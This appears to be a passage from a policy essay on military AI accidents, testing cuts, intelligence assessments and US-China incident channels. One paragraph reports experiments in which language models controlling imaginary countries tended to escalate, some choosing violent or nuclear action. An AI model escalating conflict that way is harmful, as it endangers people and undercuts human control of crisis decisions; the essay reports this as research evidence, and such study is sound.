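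The V-22 case is therefore evidence that cutting tests can lead to accidents, but not that foreign rivals cause the cuts. A rival could still create similar incentives. Under Hegseth's January 2026 memo, for example, a manager might skip a test for fear of losing money to a faster project.

Business offers closer examples of rivalry. Scharre suggests that competition may have played a role in accidents with self-driving cars and with automation on airliners. He cites Boeing's hurry to match Airbus with the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. But Boeing feared losing orders, and it knew roughly what Airbus was selling without having to guess from procurement notices.

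### Accidents that more tests might not prevent

In December 2000 another V-22 crashed in North Carolina, killing its crew of four. The review panel traced the accident to a hydraulic leak and a software flaw. An electric wire had rubbed through a hydraulic line, which left one rotor responding more slowly than the other. Pilots had shown in simulators that they could fly the aircraft in this condition. But when the crew followed the emergency procedure and repeatedly reset the flight controls, the software flaw combined with the leak to make them lose control. Nobody had noticed the flaw in more than four years of laboratory tests and flights. Ten months earlier, a pilot with a similar leak had landed safely, so close to the runway that he had no time for the reset.

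In a 1984 book, the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are unavoidable in technologies that are both complex, so that small faults combine in ways nobody foresees, and tightly coupled, so that one fault leads to the next before anyone can intervene. He called these accidents "normal" because they are unavoidable, not because they are frequent. Managers can't easily protect against both problems, because tight coupling calls for central control and fixed procedures, while unforeseen combinations call for people on the spot who can improvise.

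Simple arithmetic supports Perrow. A machine with 100 parts that can each fail has 4,950 possible pairs of failures and 161,700 sets of three. At ten tests a day, engineers would need about 16 months to try every pair and 44 years to try every set of three. Rare failures are just as difficult to test for. The V-22's flight controls were required to have no more than one catastrophic failure in 10 million flight hours. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence would have taken about 30 million flight hours without such a failure, and the V-22 and its predecessor had flown about 6,000 between them. Engineers instead used analysis to show that the design met the requirement, as is standard in the industry.

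People who believe testing prevents accidents can also cite the North Carolina crash as evidence. Boeing had never tested the software with that particular hydraulic failure, and began testing such combinations afterwards. A follower of Perrow would answer that someone can always name the test that would have caught an accident after it happens, but nobody could have run every such test beforehand. Both arguments are partly right. Perrow's theory implies that testing can't prevent every accident, but it is consistent with less testing causing more of them.

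In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that Perrow and his critics start too late, because they study how armed forces run a system after receiving it, when designers have already made most of the decisions that affect safety. He cites one study of military aviation accidents that estimates 70 to 90% of such decisions are made at the concept stage. The American armed forces have usually bought software by a "waterfall" method, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and users try it only near the end, when changing a dangerous design is slow and expensive.

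Ding gives the example of an early control panel for the Patriot air-defence system. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who tested it, recalled that an insect could land on the panel and change the settings. The Army had already spent the money, so it fielded the panel anyway. More testing at the end would not have helped, because testing had already found the fault.

A failure of the Patriot in February 1991 shows how trials can miss a fault if they don't resemble real use. An Iraqi missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers after a Patriot battery failed to track it. The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second, but stored each tenth with an error of about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours of continuous running, the error had grown:

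100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 ticks × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

In that time the incoming missile travelled more than half a kilometre, so the radar searched the wrong part of the sky. After eight hours the error would have been less than a tenth as large, so even a thousand eight-hour trials might all have succeeded. Specialists had found the problem and written a correction, but according to Ding they gave it low priority because they didn't expect soldiers to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Iraq intended the deaths, so this was an accident only in the sense that the defence failed.

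Ding's main cases include two in which weapons killed people by mistake. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so the crew had to get it from smaller displays while fighting Iranian gunboats. Navy investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. A test against its specification would presumably have found the same, and the Navy had been developing the system since the 1960s, so haste is not an obvious explanation.

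During the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust it. It also pointed out that there had been few real targets. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. If the software had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile only once in 10,000 sorties, it would have made about four mistakes.

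Ding does not deny that the crews made errors, but he argues that the way contractors and officials had developed the software made those errors more likely. He makes the same argument about the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with an oil tanker in 2017 after its steering software confused the crew. Ten sailors died. His contrasting case is the 2021 Kabul airlift, during which an Air Force software team called Kessel Run kept upgrading its programs. Many systems built by the waterfall method have had no such accidents, and four cases are too few to establish how often each method leads to them, especially as Ding chose three of the cases because something had gone wrong.

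Ding's theory partly supports Hegseth's plan for field experiments, because early use can lead to design changes while they are still cheap. But this works only if somebody corrects the faults that users find before units depend on the system. Ding also warns that acting on users' feedback may cost too much when an armed force buys ready-made commercial software. Much of what the Pentagon now wants to deploy within 30 days is software of this kind.

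### Drone boats and other recent trials

The best-documented recent failures of autonomous military systems occurred during the US Navy's trials of drone boats. In July 2025, off California, one boat stalled because of a software fault, and another ran into its side and jumped over its deck. Reuters obtained videos of the collision. A few weeks earlier, a support boat was towing a drone boat when the drone suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and its captain fell into the water, but rescuers picked him up and he declined medical treatment.

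The videos confirm the collision, but its cause is less certain. A single anonymous source told Reuters that both accidents resulted from a mix of software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and another supplier's software. The Navy and the boats' makers declined to comment, and the Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause. The Pentagon also reportedly suspended a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the software, but the suspension does not establish that L3Harris was at fault.

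Foreign rivalry clearly played a part here, as it did not with the V-22. American commanders say they need swarms of drones to hinder a Chinese attack on Taiwan, and in 2023 the Pentagon started a $1 billion programme, Replicator, to acquire thousands of them quickly. One manufacturer, BlackSea, was producing dozens of boats a month while the Navy was still finding faults like these. But commanders were reacting to the war in Ukraine and the danger of an invasion, not to a report that China had better drone boats. There is also no public evidence that the Navy skipped a planned test. Both accidents happened in trials, which are meant to reveal such faults before a boat carries explosives.

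Other trials have gone wrong. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats using software from Anduril, an American weapons company, had failed during a Navy exercise that May, and that a test of the company's counter-drone system had started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Anduril replied that it tests often and expects failures. That defence is reasonable only if the company corrects the faults before the systems enter service.

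No public case yet includes every step of the argument, from an assessment of a rival's AI to a skipped test to a fatal accident. The V-22 case involved missing tests and deaths, but no foreign rival. There was a foreign rival in the drone-boat case, but nobody died and no tests are known to have been missing.

### Alleged errors by targeting software

The most serious allegations about AI targeting concern Lavender, an Israeli decision support system. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, reported the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike. They also said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war, found that about 10% were wrong, and then approved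 the system for wide use.

The Israeli armed forces denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database that helped analysts compare intelligence sources. No public investigation has had access to the system's records. The claim that Lavender caused deaths by misidentifying people therefore remains an allegation, though a detailed one from several people who said they had used the system. Ten per cent of the 37,000 people listed would be 3,700 misidentifications, but the figures don't show how many deaths resulted, because the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list and officers may have removed some of the wrong names.

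If the officers' account is accurate, it is a poor example of rushed deployment leading to unknown risk. A sample of several hundred is large enough to estimate an error rate of 10% to within a few percentage points. Commanders would have known roughly how often the software was wrong and judged that acceptable. They were also responding to Hamas's attack of October 2023, not to another country's progress in AI. The brief approvals are more relevant to the argument, because a person checking for 20 seconds can't correct many of the errors that testing has revealed.

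### Whether armed forces insist on reliable weapons

One objection to the argument that rushed deployment causes accidents is that soldiers don't want weapons that might kill them. Scharre accepts much of this, writing in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that armed forces have strong institutional reasons to demand robust equipment, and that they often accept something larger or harder to use than a civilian product to get it. But two former directors of the Pentagon's testing office, whose staff Hegseth has since halved, warn in War on the Rocks (2025) of the risks of fielding software without rigorous testing.

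But armed forces can want reliable weapons and still tolerate many accidents. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, according to Scharre. Accidents caused nearly 32% of all deaths in the armed forces, and 19% of those in Iraq and 16% of those in Afghanistan. He concludes that armed forces neither demand nor expect an accident-free record in most of what they do. The figures cover accidents of every kind, so they are better evidence of how dangerous military life is than of how commanders judge an unreliable weapon.

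Submarines show that rivalry need not lead to carelessness. After USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, during the Cold War, the US Navy set up a strict programme of checks called SUBSAFE. Its submarines have had very few serious accidents since. Researchers who study "high reliability organisations" attribute such records to experienced crews, deference to expertise and a habit of learning from failure. Soviet and later Russian submarines have had a much higher accident rate, despite the same rivalry. The difference favours the view that accidents depend on organisations, but it also partly fits the race models, because the Soviet navy was often trying to catch up and several of those models predict that the weaker side takes greater risks.

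The V-22's later history also supports the organisational view. The Pentagon grounded the aircraft for 17 months, and a second series of flight tests ran from May 2002 to June 2005 (Congressional Research Service, 2005). Navy testers were satisfied that the programme had solved the technical problems. But the commander of the V-22 maintenance squadron had admitted falsifying records to make the aircraft look easier to maintain, and no flight test would have prevented that. Fatal crashes continued after the V-22 entered service, including one in California in 2022 that killed five Marines. In December 2025, GAO was still urging the Pentagon to respond better to the aircraft's safety risks, share more safety data and review its maintenance procedures (Defense One, 2025).

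### Why there is no accident rate

No government publishes how many accidents involve military AI or how many hours its forces use AI. Armed forces generally classify accidents by injuries and cost, so a collision between drone boats may appear in the same category as one between ordinary boats. Ten extra deaths from AI would not stand out in the annual total either. Scharre's figure works out at about 333 accidental deaths a year, and chance alone would typically move that total by about 18 in either direction, even if the deaths were independent of one another.

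Public trackers depend on journalists. The OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025) is an entry in a database of AI incidents, with an AI-written summary and a warning not to treat it as the OECD's official view. The public did not know about the July collision until Reuters obtained the videos. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the collision as apparently the first high-profile accident of its kind, which may mean that such collisions are rare or that they usually aren't filmed.

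Even a complete list of accidents would not give an accident rate, which also depends on how much the systems were used. Five accidents in 100,000 hours of use is a rate a hundred times as high as five in 10 million. To find out whether haste affects the risk, researchers would also need data on programmes that had no accidents. Suppose that 4 of 20 rushed programmes have a fatal accident, and 8 of 80 unhurried ones do. The rushed programmes then have twice the risk, 20% rather than 10%. But someone who studied only the accidents would see that two-thirds of them happened in unhurried programmes, and could easily conclude that haste was unimportant.

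A comparison like this could also exaggerate the effect of haste, because difficult machines are more likely both to fall behind schedule and to fail. The V-22 programme began losing time in 1997 partly because the aircraft needed modifications and much unplanned maintenance. Those problems encouraged managers to cut tests, but the same problems might have led to crashes even if crews had flown all 103 test conditions.

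## Measures to improve assessments and prevent accidents

The two drone boats that collided off California in July 2025 both belonged to the US Navy, so nobody had to ask whether it was an attack. If one of them had hit a Chinese coastguard ship near Taiwan, Chinese officials would have had to decide, perhaps within minutes, whether the software had failed or an American officer had ordered the collision.

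### How an accident could become a crisis

If a military AI system causes damage without an order to attack, its government knows that it malfunctioned, but a rival sees only the damage. A denial is weak evidence, because a government that had ordered an attack might deny it too. The rival has to rely on its existing beliefs, which depend on how tense relations are.

Suppose that on any day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a faulty drone boat rams a foreign ship. In calm times the chance that its government orders a ramming is 1 in 10,000, and in a crisis it is 1 in 100. If a ramming then happens, the chance that someone ordered it is:

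- In calm times: 0.0001 ÷ (0.0001 + 0.001) ≈ 9%
- In a crisis: 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.001) ≈ 91%

The numbers are invented, but they show how a rival could reasonably dismiss a fault one month and treat an identical one as an attack the next.

Decision support systems may leave commanders less time to find out what happened. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that the superpowers kept the Cold War's smaller conflicts from growing into a war between them partly because their leaders could talk to each other and had hours to decide. If software proposes a response within seconds, a commander may feel that waiting an hour for an explanation is reckless. But the same software could also give the commander more time to think, by sorting radar tracks and radio messages faster than staff can.

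Two accidents in which AI had no known part give some idea of how rivals behave. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, a fellow nuclear power. The missile killed nobody and Pakistan did not retaliate, which shows that a serious accident need not escalate, at least when relations are fairly calm. India acknowledged the mistake two days later, and Pakistani officials complained that it had not told them at once, although the two armies have a hotline. In January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American bases in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran and killed all 176 people aboard. An Iranian commander said the operator had mistaken it for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors and had ten seconds to decide. This accident shows how a short deadline in a crisis can lead to a fatal mistake.

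The experimental evidence is mixed. In a wargame that RAND described in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, but that was a single game. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found in his own wargames that players responded less aggressively to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. President Trump similarly called off strikes on Iran in 2019 after it shot down an American drone. An accident that destroys only machines may therefore be less dangerous than one that kills sailors.

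*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment that put language models in charge of imaginary countries. All five models tested tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found similar behaviour. The models in these experiments are now old, and they could use their imaginary weapons without a human commander's approval. The results are a reason not to let a language model run a crisis, but they don't show how a government would react if a rival's system malfunctioned.

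No AI accident is publicly known to have escalated into fighting between states. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, expects fatal AI mistakes to recur but says specialists still lack concrete scenarios of how such errors could start or widen a war. The danger is plausible enough to justify precautions that require few resources, but there is too little evidence to judge the value of more demanding ones.

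### Better assessments

The easiest improvement is to report requests, awards and fielding on separate lines. An entry for the unit in Anhui might read: "Cyber range compatible with DeepSeek. Requested March 2025. Award: none found. In use: unknown." If someone then wrote that the unit "uses" DeepSeek, an editor could see that this contradicted the entry. For ministers who need a single answer, an analyst can add her best estimate below the entry, with a probability and a level of confidence, and they can still see how much of it is inference.

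Agencies that don't want Beijing to learn how little they know could wait several years before publishing their confidence levels. Outsiders could still use them to check the agencies' record.

Scoring past forecasts would show whether "probably" means what it should. A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an analyst forecasts whether units will publish award notices within a year of their requests, and 70% of them do:

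| Probability she gives each time | Average score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | (0.7 × 0.09) + (0.3 × 0.49) = 0.21 |
| 90% | (0.7 × 0.01) + (0.3 × 0.81) = 0.25 |

By answering "90%", she correctly judges that awards are likely, but she is so overconfident that she scores no better than someone who answers "50%" every time.

Intelligence agencies can feasibly score their analysts' forecasts. In 2014 David Mandel and Alan Barnes published scores for 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, and found them accurate and, if anything, underconfident. Forecasts about military AI are harder to score, because analysts may never learn whether a Chinese headquarters used a particular model. They can partly address this by forecasting things that will become visible, such as award notices, repeat tenders or drones at an airbase. A poor record on those questions would be a reason for caution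 about their judgements on hidden software, although a good record would not prove those judgements right.

Outside review can catch errors that colleagues share, but it can also make an estimate worse. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let outside experts see the agency's secret evidence on Soviet forces and write a competing assessment. The panel on Soviet aims, led by the historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B. Its organisers deliberately chose people who took a darker view of the Soviet Union than the agencies did. Team B accused the CIA of mirror-imaging, or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, and concluded that Moscow was seeking military superiority. It predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. When the panel found no evidence that the Soviets had deployed a new system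 for detecting submarines without sound, it suggested that they might have deployed one secretly.

The 1976 Team B panel was made up of pessimists, so it was likely to raise the estimate whatever the evidence. Its defenders can point out that the CIA had underestimated Soviet missile deployments in the 1960s, and that mirror-imaging is a real fault. An agency could run a fairer test by giving the same files to two teams, one arguing that the rival is stronger than analysts think and the other that it is weaker, and later scoring both. A review of Chinese military AI would be as one-sided as Team B if it were staffed only by people who want tighter chip controls, or only by people who sell chips.

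### Protecting tests

An independent test office works because its staff don't lose their jobs if a weapon fails. Soon after Congress created the Pentagon's test office in 1983, trials showed that the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun was hardly better than the weapons soldiers already had. The defence secretary cancelled the gun in 1985, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion.

When Hegseth halved the test office, he objected that such work slows delivery. Finding a fault does cause delay, but skipping the test leaves the fault in place. A 2011 Pentagon review of dozens of late programmes found that problems revealed by tests had caused far more delay than running the tests. The test office helped write the review and had an interest in the result, though the result isn't surprising.

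Staged fielding means giving a system to a few units and checking the results before expanding. Suppose a patrol vehicle has a fault that makes it fire wrongly once in 2,000 hours on average, and each vehicle runs for 10 hours a week. If an army fields 500 vehicles at once, it can expect 2.5 wrongful shootings in the first week. If it starts with ten, it can expect one in the first 20 weeks. But a small stage takes a long time to show that such faults are rare. To show with 95% confidence that the fault occurs less than once in 2,000 hours, the army needs about 6,000 hours without a wrongful shooting, which would take ten vehicles 60 weeks.

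Commanders who object to that delay could send out all 500 vehicles with soldiers controlling the guns and the software only recording when it would have fired. The vehicles would complete 6,000 hours in little more than a week, and engineers could compare the software's choices with the soldiers'. This trial would not test whether soldiers trust the software too much once it controls the gun, or whether an enemy could fool it. An army could test for those dangers in small stages after the recorded trial had exposed the common errors.

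Rules can make such steps compulsory. The main American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as well as realistic tests and further tests after software changes. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some weapons, such as those that defend a base or a ship under human supervision, are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for an urgent military need.

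The directive also doesn't clearly cover decision support systems, which propose targets but don't fire weapons. It would therefore do little about software like Lavender, or about most of the commercial models that Hegseth wants in service within 30 days.

The 2023 version of the directive was still in force in late February 2026, when OpenAI published language from its Pentagon contract that cited it. It may not last, because it is department policy and not law. Hegseth can change it, and his Barrier Removal Board can waive it. Congress has required the Pentagon to report any change to the directive within 30 days, so legislators should at least learn of one. Putting the testing requirements into law would protect them better. The law should require realistic tests but leave out technical details because, as defenders of speed would point out, laws take too long to amend when the technology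 changes.

### Measures between states

Confidence-building measures are steps such as notifications and hotlines that lower the chance of accidental conflict. Fujimoto and Benz distinguish them from arms control, which sets limits on weapons. Arms control depends on inspection, and AI is very hard to inspect. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. No instrument can similarly distinguish banned from permitted software in a drone.

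In their CNAS paper on international stability, Michael Horowitz and Scharre propose measures that need less inspection. One is an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies promised to keep their ships from harassing one another and to meet every year to discuss complaints. Others include marking autonomous vehicles so that foreign crews can recognise them, and keeping such vehicles out of agreed areas. A captain who knows that an approaching boat has no crew is more likely to consider that it may be malfunctioning. A government could mark its boats falsely, but a rival that found out would stop giving it the benefit of the doubt.

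Wider agreements have attracted many countries, but the most important ones have withdrawn or never joined. In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it promise, among other things, to test military AI rigorously for well-defined uses and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. By the end of 2024, 58 countries had endorsed it, but not China or Russia. The declaration isn't legally binding, and American officials dropped a passage on human control of nuclear weapons from the revised text of November 2023.

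A separate series of summits on military AI has lost support. China and the United States both backed the statement from The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the summit's "blueprint" but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a declaration on human responsibility, testing and training. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine, but not China or the United States. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were in a prisoner's dilemma, wanting responsible limits but not wanting to restrict themselves while Russia and China moved fast.

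A voluntary text may help allies agree on what adequate testing means before their forces operate together, and legislators can hold their own government to the promise it made. Critics reasonably ask what else it can achieve without the two strongest powers. China remains engaged with the subject, however, and in November 2026 it joined the Netherlands in a statement supporting international rules on military AI, according to the Egyptian news site ElBalad.

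### The US–China channel

After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical, but the White House writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where Beijing writes "AI". Neither text defines "incident". According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, the announcement also gave no starting date and left open what each side would tell the other.

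It is doubtful whether the channel covers military accidents. According to the Chinese business news service Yicai, China's commerce ministry said in September that the first AI dialogue had taken place within the trade talks. The leading officials are the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly gave civilian examples. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. He said both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents, then a shared threshold for passing the reports on.

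There is no public record of either government using the channel. The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News, but by early December it was still unclear from public reports whether it had taken place.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". No written statement records this. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news article from Centrum.cz, notes that China's account mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems, and that nobody has explained whether a person must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. The understanding would probably not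 apply to a drone boat ramming a ship by mistake, because that isn't a major operation.

The armed forces have their own contacts, which are more relevant to such a collision. American and Chinese officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a memorandum on preventing accidents remained unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

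The main objection to all these channels is that governments close them when they are most needed. China suspended the maritime safety talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and the talks resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. In February 2023, while the talks were suspended, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

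Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to talk regularly before a crisis. Routine contact between duty officers may be easier to maintain than ministers' phone calls, because answering is less of a political gesture. This argument is only partly convincing, since China suspended a routine meeting in 2022. But a channel that works in nine incidents out of ten is still worth having, provided no commander assumes the rival will answer.

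### Whether openness calms a rival

Governments that talk about safety have to decide how much to reveal. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the US and China to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. Those are mainly commercial models, but the same question arises for weapons. Showing a rival careful testing may reduce its need to cut its own, but showing it an impressive new weapon may make it hurry to match it. In race models, either effect can occur, depending on how decisive the race is and whether the sides can respond to each other.

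In practice, it is hard to disclose how a military AI system was tested without revealing what it can do. A report that a targeting aid makes one error in 10,000 uses, except in snow, shows that its owner tests carefully, but it also reveals that the aid is usually accurate and has a weakness in snow that an enemy could exploit.

| What a government reveals | How it might calm a rival | What could go wrong |
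|---|---|---|
| Its testing rules, and how often it waives them | The rival sees that it isn't cutting tests | It may publish rules that it doesn't follow |
| What a drone does when it loses radio contact | The rival can recognise a fault | The rival may jam the radio to stop the drone |
| Error rates in particular conditions | The rival sees that tests are realistic | The rival learns where the weapon is weak |
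| Demonstrations of new weapons | The rival may be deterred from attacking | The rival may speed up its own programme |

The United States has shared weapons safety methods with an enemy before. In 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, publicly described the electronic locks that prevented unauthorised use of American nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. Such locks make a bomb safer without making it more destructive, whereas better testing often makes an AI weapon more effective as well as safer. Governments therefore have more reason to keep their testing methods secret.

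Suspicion about motives makes this worse. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials value safety talks partly because the talks reveal China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials who read it a reason to share less.

The best candidates for disclosure are therefore testing rules, counts of waivers, and safeguards like McNaughton's locks, such as how a crew recalls a drone or switches it off. A rival would learn little from these about how well a weapon fights. Counts of waivers matter because Beijing can already read Directive 3000.09 but can't see how often the Pentagon waives it. Detailed error rates and demonstrations are harder to justify as safety measures, though a government may still want a demonstration to deter an attack. Nobody has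 shown that a government slowed down after learning how carefully its rival tested, so the calming effect remains a reasonable hope, and the measures most worth trying are those that would do little harm if it proved wrong.
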